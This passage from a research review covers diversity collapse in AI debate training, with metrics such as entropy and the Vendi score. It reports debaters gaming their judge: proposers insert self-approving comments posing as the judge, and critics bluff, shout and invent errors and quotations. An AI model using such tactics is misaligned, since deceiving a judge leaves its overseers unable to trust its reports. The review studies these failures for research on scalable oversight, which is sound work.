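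Of the three runs, this one comes closest to a complete collapse of tactics. It may also have reduced the number of arguments, because a critic who calls every bridge plan a disgrace no longer raises the flood, the school or the monument.

Even so, the proposals became more accurate. This is partly because training compared each proposal's reward with the average for eight proposals on the same problem. Suppose four of the eight are correct, and the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 10% of correct proposals and 2% of incorrect ones. The average reward is 0.06. Correct proposals score 0.04 above that on average and incorrect ones 0.04 below, so training still favours correct answers. The learning signal disappears only if the judge rejects correct and incorrect proposals equally often.

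The result comes from a single random seed. With the weaker judge, debate produced more accurate proposals than the single-player baseline but less accurate ones than direct training on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. Accuracy rose with all of them. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why its trainers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within the limit.

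### One tactic in nearly every solution

The problems that Kenton and colleagues used left more room for improvement. The judge alone solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing, and the debating model started slightly below that. The team ran the single-player baseline three times, debate four times with different settings, and direct training on correct answers once.

Without a critic to oppose it, the proposer learned to add comments approving of its own solution, written as if by the judge or the missing critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did at 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

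In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the secretary types letter 8 before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. It added reassurances that the logic was sound, and the judge agreed. The correct number is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it at any point among the remaining letters.

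This is the clearest measured convergence in any of the three experiments, and it occurred in the baseline, which involved no debate. The mathematical solutions may still have varied, because the model could attach the same approving commentary to a geometric argument or an algebraic one.

Related training methods carry a similar risk. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained against their own judgments, without reference answers or debate. This training assumes that a model's judgment of an answer tracks whether the answer is correct, and Zhou argues that this assumption fails for structural reasons.

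With a critic present, the proposer did not show the same hacking behaviour late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for direct training on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. Debate also kept most of its gain as training continued, while the baseline's accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate's peak accuracy was better than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

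Slower training may also explain part of the difference. To keep training stable, the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as large as the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer was therefore under less pressure per step to find the judge's weaknesses. The critic may have prevented some judge hacking, or slower training may only have delayed it, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

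### What the critic learned

Besides pointing out skipped steps, the critic in these experiments learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority.

A critic that concedes when the solution is correct can expect almost no reward, while a quibble that wins one vote in eight has an expected reward of 0.125. This difference is enough to explain why training kept the quibbles. Quibbling would look weak if its strength were measured across all debates, even though it may be the critic's best option against a correct solution. A fair test of collapse therefore has to compare arguments in the situations where the critic uses them.

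Two published critiques raise different objections but introduce them with the same phrase, "single, outcome-changing error", which comes from the critic's instructions. In the first debate, the proposer had found the minimum of an expression by using a value the variables cannot reach. The critic explained this correctly, and the judge agreed. In the second, the critic objected to how a correct solution handled a sequence beginning with zero, and the judge rejected the objection. Kenton and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the two examples are not evidence of how common the phrase was.

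The critic also relied on presentation. In a post about the experiments, Kenton and colleagues describe bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. The critic did this even when its critiques had a word limit, and in preliminary runs without a limit, accuracy collapsed. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic came to rely mostly on bluffs, including made-up quotations.

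Lack of ability does not fully explain these habits. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on fixed solutions, rewarding it for correctly saying whether each was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was reluctant to change its first impression. In either case, a critic that recognises a real error may gain little by explaining it.

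### Why tactics spread faster than arguments

The same experiments indirectly support the expectation that tactics narrow sooner than argument types. A model rewarded by the judge did nearly as well on new problems as on its training problems. The gap was much larger when the reward came from correct answers. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap considerably for correct answers but only slightly for the judge's approval.

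Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to make the same errors on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. This is a reasonable guess, but they say they do not yet fully understand the gap, and they did not measure the spread of individual tactics.

If this is right, adding questions may do little to keep tactics varied. More questions require more mathematical arguments, but they also give the model more chances to use whatever works on the judge.

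### Instructions that lose to the reward

The critic was reluctant to concede with either of the two prompts it was given. Kenton and colleagues tried the standard instructions and a set that told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that it was right. By the end of training, critics with either prompt attacked and quibbled in the same way.

Proposers responded similarly to instructions that opposed the reward. Kenton and colleagues told some of them to give convincing but wrong answers. At first these proposers complied, sometimes so clumsily that they mentioned their instructions in the solution. Later they ignored the instructions and solved the problems properly, probably because a correct solution was usually the easier way to win. Their peak accuracy was about the same as that of proposers with ordinary prompts.

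In one case, however, a critic prompted to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge kept accepting them. Training removes a prompted behaviour only when that behaviour loses votes. Prompting a debater to be honest therefore gives little lasting protection if the judge rewards dishonesty.

No one in these experiments asked the debaters to vary their arguments. By the same reasoning, the effect of such an instruction would probably fade if the less familiar arguments won less often.

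### What an opponent removes and what it encourages

The three runs support the view that an opponent makes shallow tactics less effective, but also the view that it brings shallow tactics of its own. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters quoted more evidence, while the single-player model repeated itself, and Kenton and colleagues' proposers stopped speaking for the judge. However, the critics in both mathematics experiments made emphatic and sometimes baseless attacks.

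These views are compatible if a tactic survives mainly where nobody can expose it. In the simplest format, a critic challenges the proposer's solution, but nobody answers the critic. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, neither debater had the last word, and the reported change, more quotation, was harmless. That experiment also used a different task, models and training method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

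Kenton and colleagues provide a better comparison in runs where the proposer could answer the critique in front of a weakened judge. The proposer's opening solutions were relatively plain, but its replies used capital letters and accusations. Speaking last seems to encourage such tactics in either role, but it can't be the whole explanation. The critic kept bluffing even though the proposer could now respond, and a chance to reply helps little if the judge cannot tell which side is right.

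In a preliminary test, Kenton and colleagues replaced the critic with a second solution and asked the judge to choose the better one. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than in the ordinary baseline. At least in that test, the judge was easier to exploit when comparing two polished solutions than when hearing someone criticise one.

How much a repetitive critic matters depends on what the training is for. Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so they accept a critic that lies as long as it pushes the proposer towards correct and honest solutions. The rising accuracy in the Qwen run suggests that this approach can work even with a critic that condemns everything.

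But a critic that makes the same complaint about every solution gives the proposer no reason to fix any particular mistake. The judge then has to spot the differences between solutions without help. The harm is greater if people also rely on the debates to check a model's work, because they hear the complaint and never learn about the flaw.

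## How to measure variety and strength together

To find out whether training has made a debater drop good arguments or only weak ones, an evaluator would choose a fixed set of questions, sample many speeches on each at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and label the arguments by type. The evaluator would then measure how varied the arguments are and how often each type wins against a fixed opponent, as decided by a judge that was not used in training.

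### Questions and samples

Every checkpoint should get the same questions, because questions about rivers produce different arguments from questions about schools even if the model hasn't changed. A critic should also get the same solutions each time. If it criticised each checkpoint's own solutions, the proposer could improve and stop making the mistakes that some objections depend on, and the critic's range of objections would seem to narrow even if the critic hadn't changed. The instructions and the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, should also stay fixed.

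Each speech should come from a separate debate, because speeches in the same debate influence each other. Nguyen and colleagues likewise distinguish variety among agents within a session from variety among the final answers of independent sessions.

The samples need to be large, because an argument missing from a small sample may be rare rather than lost. An argument that appears in 1% of a model's speeches has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 50, and an evaluator needs about 300 speeches for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

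Small samples also understate variety because they miss rare types. The bootstrap, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, redraws the sample with replacement, which adds duplicates that look like repetition. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) avoids the bootstrap for this reason. It estimates that 73 websites contained the equivalent of 12.0 distinct designs. Leaving out one site at a time gave a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0, while repeatedly drawing 66 of the 73 gave 11.0 to 12.8. When two reasonable methods give such different intervals, a small change in variety on one question is weak evidence of a real difference.

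### Labelling argument types

The labelling method that Kim and colleagues used for essays would also work for speeches. Each pair of arguments gets one of four labels: equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The two human annotators agreed on these labels with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.80 when the four labels were reduced to two, substantial overlap (the first two) and anything less, so the two-way distinction is more reliable.

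Arguments that overlap in pairs do not always form clear groups. An objection about children reaching school may overlap with one about ambulances using the same road, which may overlap with one about slow rescues during a flood, even though the first and third objections have little in common. The evaluator has to decide whether such a chain counts as one type, preferably before seeing any results. Kim and colleagues' unique rate doesn't require this decision because it uses the pair labels directly, but it also doesn't produce a list of types whose win rates the evaluator could measure.

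Speeches from all checkpoints should go into one pool before labelling, with the checkpoint hidden from the labeller. Otherwise the flood objection might receive a different label at each stage of training. Fifty speeches from each of five checkpoints make 31,125 pairs per question. It takes less work to build a list of argument types from a sample of pairs and then assign the remaining speeches to those types, with a "none of these" option so that new arguments aren't forced into existing types. Tactics need a separate set of labels.

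### Four measures of variety

Measures of word-sequence overlap take the least computation. One divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of sequences. Another, Self-BLEU, scores how much each text shares with the others, and researchers often report 1 − Self-BLEU so that higher means more varied. These measures detect repeated wording but can't distinguish a new argument from an old one reworded. When Nguyen and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B revise its own answers to creative problem-solving tasks, 1 − Self-BLEU rose from 47.7 to 52.1 on a scale of 100, while their measure of variety in meaning stayed at 1.67.

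Mean embedding distance tries to capture meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) defines the measure for n texts as

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) Σ dᵢⱼ, with dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))

where f(x) is the embedding of text x, cos is the cosine similarity and the sum covers every pair once. Noisy or irrelevant text can raise this number, as *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns. It can also rise when arguments disappear. Suppose a critic raises four objections equally often, each at a distance of 0.4 from the others. A quarter of all pairs concern the same objection, so the mean distance is about 0.30. If the critic then keeps only two objections, 0.8 apart, the mean rises to 0.40 although half the objections have gone.

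Entropy over argument types uses the labels. If pₐ is the share of speeches that make argument a, then

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

With natural logarithms, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so the entropy H is 0.80. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of types, which is 2.2 here. The critic is therefore as varied as one that uses 2.2 types equally often. Three equal shares would give an entropy of 1.10 and an effective number of 3.

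The effective number depends on how finely the labeller divides the arguments. If the type with a 0.7 share is split into two equal types, such as the height of the deck and the danger from floating debris, the effective number rises from 2.2 to 3.6 even though the model hasn't changed. Entropy also doesn't depend on which argument has which share. A critic that shifts from 70% flood objections to 70% school objections can keep the same score, so reports should give each argument's share alongside the score.

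The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, extends the effective number to texts without labels. It starts with a table K of the similarity between every pair of texts, where each text has a similarity of 1 with itself. Dividing K by the number of texts gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the variation spreads over independent directions, add up to 1. The score is

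VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If speeches of the same type are identical and speeches of different types have zero similarity, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the types' shares, and the example above again gives 2.2. In the case where mean distance rose from 0.30 to 0.40, the Vendi score correctly shows a loss, falling from 2.6 to 2.0.

Real speeches about the same bridge always have something in common, which lowers the score. Three equally common objections score only 1.6 if each pair has a similarity of 0.8. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, sets of fifteen argumentative essays that Qwen3-8B wrote for the same prompt scored 1.52 on average, but this isn't a count of the model's arguments. Scores can be compared only when the question, embedding and sample size are the same.

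*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections with a controlled number of categories, varying how evenly items were divided among the categories and how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance tracked these changes only about half as well on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and the researchers advise against using it. For general use, they recommend Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network that links the texts, followed by the Vendi score. Their tests used single sentences, so the ranking may not hold for whole speeches.

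The choice of embedding also matters. In the same tests, an embedding built to represent writing style did not detect differences in meaning, although it might suit a study of tactics. For argument types, the main measure should be entropy over checked labels. The Vendi score can serve as a second measure because it doesn't depend on the labeller's categories.

### Measuring strength

In self-play, a debater's win rate can stay near one half throughout training because its opponent improves at the same pace. An evaluator therefore needs to test every checkpoint against the same opponent, or better, the same small pool of opponents, since a single opponent may have an unusual weakness.

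A debater's strength should be measured with a judge that wasn't used to train it, like the second judge that Arnesen and colleagues used, because the training judge's verdicts are likely to overstate that strength. Two automatic judges can still share a bias toward common arguments, so it is useful to have people judge a subset of the debates as a check.

Estimating the win rate of a single argument type takes many debates. After 100 debates, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. A gap between 60% and 65% reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 750 debates per argument type.

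If the evaluator restores a lost argument by reusing an early speech, such as the one about the flood, the speech may lose because the early model wrote badly, even if the objection is strong. The evaluator can instead have the final model write a speech making the same objection, but that model may argue it poorly because it rarely made the objection later in training. Testing both speeches gives an idea of how much the writing affects the result.

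### Leaving out arguments that cannot win

Random text would score very well on most measures of variety, so Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety together with quality in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. In 108 open-ended programming tasks, they counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs as the same if they gave identical results.

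On ordinary measures, models trained on preferences often scored as less varied than their untuned counterparts, but the order reversed when the measure also counted quality. The preference-trained models' valid programs were less varied among themselves, but these models wrote so many more valid programs that they scored higher overall. An evaluator who sees only the combined figure would miss that the valid programs were less varied.

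*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures variety among all outputs and again among only the correct ones, and attributes the difference to the variety of errors. A drop in variety among correct outputs indicates genuine narrowing, not just a loss of varied errors.

The exact formula matters here. For programs, Shypula and colleagues' pairwise measure treats a valid program and a broken one as different. If half of a model's programs are broken and the valid ones are all identical, it scores about 0.5, and repairing the broken ones to match would lower the score to zero. For stories they use

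d(a, b) = V(a) V(b) (1 − Sim(a, b))

where V is quality from 0 to 1 and Sim is similarity. Under this formula, an output with no quality adds nothing. For debate, V could be 1 for arguments whose win rate passes a threshold and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a critic starts with seven objections to the steel bridge. Three are strong, and the critic wins about 65% of the debates in which it uses them. Each appears in a fifth of the speeches. The other four win about 20% of the time, and each appears in a tenth of the speeches. The effective number of types is 6.6. If training leaves only the three strong objections, in equal shares, that number falls to 3, but the effective number of strong objections stays at 3. If training leaves only the flood objection, both numbers fall to 1, which is mode collapse.

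The evaluator should choose the threshold before looking at the results. For example, an argument might count as strong if its win rate is within five points of the best argument's on the same question. The evaluator should then try other thresholds, because argument types near the cutoff can change the count. Where reference answers exist, the evaluator can also require that an argument be true, since win rates reflect the judge's errors.

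### Within one question and across many

Pooling speeches on different questions can hide a complete collapse. Suppose an evaluator samples 50 questions equally, no two questions share an argument type, and the effective number of argument types on each question is 2.2. The pooled effective number is then 50 × 2.2, or 110. If the model later settles on one argument per question, the pooled number is still 50, which looks like a wide repertoire even though the model now repeats the same argument in every debate on a given question.

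The variety of argument types needs a separate score for each question. Shypula and colleagues score each prompt this way and then average the scores. The spread of scores matters too, because an average of 2.2 could come from half the questions scoring 3.4 and half scoring 1.

The pooled figure is more informative for tactics. If the critic claims a catastrophic flaw in debates about bridges, schools and geometry, the repetition is clearest when the evaluator counts tactics across all the questions.

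### Repetition that a diversity penalty missed

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found a case where a measure of repetition improved during training while repetition got worse. Their evidence comes from self-play on mathematics, with no debate and no judge to persuade. They studied R-Zero, a method in which one model, the Challenger, writes problems and another, the Solver, learns from them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's attempts give its most common answer, which suggests that the problem is neither too easy nor too hard.

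R-Zero also penalises repetition. It groups the problems in a batch by shared word sequences and gives each problem a penalty equal to the fraction of the batch in its group. This penalty fell during training, even though the problems became more similar to each other and to those from earlier rounds. GPT-4o compared each new problem with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it labelled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

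The penalty compared problems only within a batch, so the Challenger could repeat a problem from an earlier batch without being penalized. It also compared wording, so it could count a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits as different from one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles, even though both need the same method.

One published example of how wording can mislead a word-overlap check is less convincing. It gives three versions of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS", but two share a run of fourteen words, so the check would probably group them if they were in the same batch. They came from different rounds, and the penalty didn't apply across rounds, so they illustrate the lack of comparison with earlier rounds better than the weakness of word overlap.

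Li and colleagues proposed a remedy for each gap. A memory stores the accepted problems from earlier rounds, and the Challenger pays a penalty for resembling them:

P = 0.5 [max similarity − 0.5]₊ + 0.5 [mean similarity − 0.25]₊

Negative values in the brackets are set to zero. The maximum term penalizes a near copy of one old problem, and the mean term penalizes a problem that resembles the old problems overall. For example, a problem with a maximum similarity of 0.9 and a mean of 0.35 receives a penalty of 0.25, half of the largest possible reward for difficulty. Stored problems also make up 30% of the Solver's training set, so that it doesn't forget older skills.

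The other remedy changes how similarity is measured. A coding model translates each problem into a short Python program that solves it, using generic variable names and keeping the numbers separate from the method. The similarity between two problems is then the similarity between the embeddings of their programs, so the chicken and car problems should be rated nearly identical.

| Average score on seven mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
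|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, 3 rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, 5 rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, 3 rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, 5 rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse kept improving where R-Zero declined. In the smaller model, removing the memory component lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the program-based comparison lowered it by 2.1. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. Later problems were generally harder for any given Solver, so these gains in variety did not come from easier problems.

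Differences of a point or two need caution, because the smaller model's score on one of the seven benchmarks moved between 2 and 16 from round to round. The duplicate rates are high partly because Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The rate should rise somewhat as the memory grows and offers more possible matches, but this can't explain why it fell under R-Diverse.

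The program-based comparison works only for problems that can be expressed in code, a limit Li and colleagues acknowledge. An objection about the village's lost monument can't be, so a debate study would have to rely on argument labels. It would also treat earlier outputs differently, because a Challenger should keep finding new problems, while a critic facing the same bridge may be right to repeat its best objection. Records from earlier checkpoints would still show which arguments have disappeared or come and go in cycles.

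### Narrow play by weak players

A model may repeat a few moves because they are the best ones. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested this explanation in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, using tic-tac-toe and three variants, with a search program as the reference for good play. This evidence also comes from outside debate, and the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples instead of learning from rewards.

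Sha and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either one optimal move per position or all the optimal moves, with or without written reasoning. They sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. Reasoning before a move lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons but substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Models trained on one move per position became more accurate, and with reasoning they played the same move almost every time, even when several moves were equally good.

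The models also played full games against a fixed pool of four programs, which ranged from random to near-optimal play. Strength alone doesn't explain the loss of variety, because many models had little variety but were still far weaker than the best program. Across checkpoints, variety also dropped sharply in the first few passes through the training data, before accuracy was high.

To find out how much variety a given accuracy allows, Sha and colleagues calculated a ceiling. In a position with n legal moves, of which k are optimal, a player that chooses an optimal move with probability p can have an entropy of at most

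H = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The player reaches this limit by spreading its choices evenly within the optimal moves and evenly within the others. With seven moves, three of them optimal, the ceiling is 2.72 bits at 60% accuracy and 1.58 bits at 100%. Raising 2 to these powers gives effective numbers of 6.6 and 3.

These are the numbers for the bridge critic that began with seven objections and kept the three strong ones. It lost only as much variety as it had to in order to stop making weak arguments. A critic that raises only the flood objection has an entropy of zero, 1.58 bits less than the first critic, and the strength of its argument doesn't explain that loss. In the board games, most models fell below the ceiling, particularly those trained on one move per position.

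Some of that gap may come from the small samples. A player that chooses evenly among seven moves has an entropy of 2.81 bits, but calculating it directly from eight sampled moves gives about 2.16 bits on average. This underestimate wouldn't explain why some models were nearly deterministic, or why models sampled in the same way differed so much.

Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety, and adding reasoning kept accuracy competitive. Raising the temperature after training increased variety much less. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 added 0.73 to the untrained model's entropy over whole games, but only 0.09 to the entropy of the model trained on single moves. An automatically optimised prompt improved the untrained model's play but reduced the number of different games against one program from 96 to 6 out of 200.

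Training a model to copy one move per position directly teaches it to be narrow, whereas debate training doesn't prescribe which argument to make. Collapse may therefore have a different cause in debate, but the ceiling still applies once someone has labelled the types of argument and measured their strength.

### Reading the results together

In the table, variety is the effective number of argument types per question, counting both weak and strong arguments. Strength is the win rate against the fixed opponent, as decided by the training judge. The two judges' results agree if their win rates move in the same direction.

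| Variety | Strength | Second judge | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Agrees | Justified convergence or collapse. Count strong types only, then restore the lost arguments and measure their win rates. |
| Down | Up | Disagrees | Probable judge hacking. Look for a tactic that recurs across questions. |
| Down | Down | Agrees | Collapse that has already cost strength, or a cycle caught at a bad moment. Compare earlier checkpoints. |
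| Down | Down | Disagrees | A debater that has moved away from the training judge's preferences. Check that judge for noise, and check accuracy where answers are known. |
| Up | Up | Agrees | A wider range of useful arguments, if the number of strong types has also risen. |
| Up | Up | Disagrees | Several ways of exploiting the training judge. Read the new types before counting them as a gain. |
| Up | Down | Agrees | Weak or irrelevant arguments added to the mix. Variety among strong types may be unchanged or lower. |
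| Up | Down | Disagrees | New arguments that the training judge may undervalue. Ask people to judge a sample. |

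## Prompting for different arguments, and what it costs

A critic that always raises the flood may still be able to raise the school road or the monument when asked. Prompting is the quickest way to find out. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. The risk is that the arguments it elicits are rare because they lose debates.

Most of the evidence comes from cooperative multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model work towards one answer. Researchers scored those debates on accuracy or creativity, not on whether a speech persuaded a judge, and the models had not been trained to debate. During such training, a reward for winning can override a prompt, as it did with the instructions Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters.

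### Why a plain request brings the usual argument

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people whose ratings train chat models. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar text better and tend to believe text that is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional responses typicality bias, and they write the reward that such raters give as

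r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true measures how well response y does the task in prompt x, and ε is noise. The middle term uses π_ref, the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, would produce y. If α is above zero, typical text scores higher than its quality alone would justify.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, each give or take 0.07. Some of this effect may not be bias, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

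Putting this reward into the KL-penalised optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Equally strong arguments keep their starting shares unless there is typicality bias, which increases the share of the most common one. Suppose the school, flood and monument objections are equally strong and start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. Cubing the shares and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the school objection to 0.78 and lowers the flood and monument objections to 0.17 and 0.05.

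*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also be more varied than the data they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset. It therefore makes sense to measure a debater's variety before trying to raise it.

### Asking for several arguments with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, so their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, uses prompts whose typical response is varied. "Give an objection to the bridge" produces the stock objection. "Give five objections" produces a list, which in their account treats its items as equally likely. "Give five objections with their probabilities" should produce something closer to the spread of objections the model learned before training on people's ratings narrowed it.

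Their ready-made prompt asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability. It tells the model to sample either from the full distribution or from its tails, where every response has a probability below 0.10. Someone who wants thirty objections makes six requests, because quality dropped when the researchers asked for too many responses at once.

The researchers tested the method by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. Direct requests kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. When the model stated probabilities for the states, the averages over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and more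 capable models gained more from it.

The probabilities may contribute less than this suggests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage after the plain request, 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. The original prompt goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. A plain request placed there reached only 76.3%, so placement seems to explain most of the gap. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, coverage was 92.4% after the plain request, 93.8% when it also asked for probabilities, and 89.3% with the original prompt.

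Anyone who wants a critic's full list of objections can therefore start by asking the critic for a plain list. Probabilities are more useful for choosing one objection per debate, since they suggest how often to use each. But they describe how common an argument is, not how often it wins, so finding out whether an objection with a probability of 0.03 is a neglected insight or a bad idea requires trial debates.

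### Personas and ways of thinking

Another method is to assign the model a persona. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, separates a stance, which fixes the position an agent defends, from a personality, which changes how it argues. It warns that agents who share one persona tend to agree too early and make the same errors. A debater with an assigned answer already has a stance, so the persona has to supply a new reason. A parent might object to the bridge because of the school road, and a hydrologist because of the flood mark. But a persona can also change only the vocabulary of an argument, so the speeches still need to be labelled by argument type.

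*Debate-to-Write* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to write argumentative essays using personas, tested with GPT-3.5, now an old model. For each essay, the model generates a new pool of personas, each with a short description and a claim about the topic, then picks three that complement one another. For an essay against free museums, it picked a historical preservationist worried about upkeep, a local representative worried about crowding and an education specialist who thought a small fee makes visitors pay attention. The three discuss the topic with a critic until they agree on a plan, and the model writes the essay from that plan.

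Nguyen and colleagues showed that debate made separate runs more alike on creative tasks, then tried to reverse that effect. They gave each of five agents a "cognitive lens", an instruction about how to think instead of whom to imitate. One agent analyses logically, another reasons by analogy, and a third starts from emotion. The prompt repeats the lens in every round, and each agent reads only the two responses least similar to its own.

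| Argumentative essays | Variety, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Variety, Gemma-3-12B | Quality, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no debate | 1.52 | 73.7 | 1.71 | 82.1 |
| Debate with identical prompts | 1.47 | 80.6 | 1.68 | 84.9 |
| Debate with expert personas | 1.67 | 82.3 | 1.75 | 85.0 |
| Debate with lenses and distant peers | 2.24 | 82.8 | 1.92 | 85.1 |

Variety here is the Vendi score within groups of five runs, which can be at most 5. A larger Qwen model scored the quality. On these essays, the extra variety did not lower the quality scores. In a small test across all the tasks, people also found the outputs from lenses more varied than those from ordinary debate on 35 of 40 prompts, and they most often judged the two equal in quality.

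Expert personas helped less because they wore off. In the Qwen runs, agents with personas began further apart than agents with identical prompts. But as agents read one another's responses, both groups converged at about the same rate. A debater in training doesn't read the other speeches sampled alongside its own, so personas might last longer there, at least until training on the reward overrides them.

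The results were worse for scientific ideas. With Qwen3-8B, lenses and distant peers raised variety from 2.47 in ordinary debate to 3.04, but quality fell from 74.0 to 71.5. (Another comparison in the same paper gives a quality of 72.6, apparently for the same setting.) Nguyen and colleagues also describe cases in which a more unusual output was less relevant or broke a condition of the task.

Some of the rise in Vendi score from 1.47 to 2.24 on the essays may come from more varied tactics. A lens is close to a debating tactic, and an emotional essay and an analytical one can count as different under the Vendi score even if they make the same point.

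### Asking for a point nobody has made

The most direct instruction is to say something new. An evaluator could keep a list of the argument types used on a question, show it to the model and ask for an objection that depends on a different reason. The evaluator would then test the new objection in debates, add it to the list and repeat, stopping when new objections win too rarely to be useful. The list should describe reasons ("the deck is too low for floods") rather than quote old speeches, because a model shown old speeches may change the wording but repeat the argument.

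In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of instruction in cooperative debate. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with an expert persona, answered multi-step reasoning questions. Normally one agent proposes an answer and the others tend to polish it. One variant told the agents to criticise earlier answers and propose new solutions. Two others kept the tone of the instructions the same but limited what the agents were shown. In the first, each agent wrote its first draft independently. In the second, the agents also exchanged no messages and were shown only the previous round's solutions.

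| How the agents worked | Similarity of final answers | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| Separate first drafts | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Separate drafts, then only solutions shared | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Told to be critical and propose new solutions | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Shared reasoning but not answers | 0.916 | 51.9% |

Telling agents to be critical produced the least similar answers, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, which Kaesberg and colleagues did not consider reliable. They think the critical prompt forced a style of answer that often didn't suit the question. Having agents work separately made answers almost as dissimilar and raised accuracy by 7.4 points. For separate first drafts, they state a gain of 3.3 points, but their means imply 4.5.

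This result comes from one dataset and a small, dated model, but the pattern is believable. An agent told to disagree must find an objection even when the previous answer was right, whereas an agent working alone differs from the others only when its own reasoning leads to a different answer. For debaters, this suggests sampling speeches independently first, then asking for new arguments only to fill gaps.

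### Drawing many candidates and keeping a varied few

Selection can also come after the writing. The debater writes many speeches, a judge estimates the strength of each, and a rule keeps a small set that is both strong and varied. A common rule picks the strongest speech first and then, at each step, the speech with the highest

score = strength − λ × (highest similarity to any speech already chosen)

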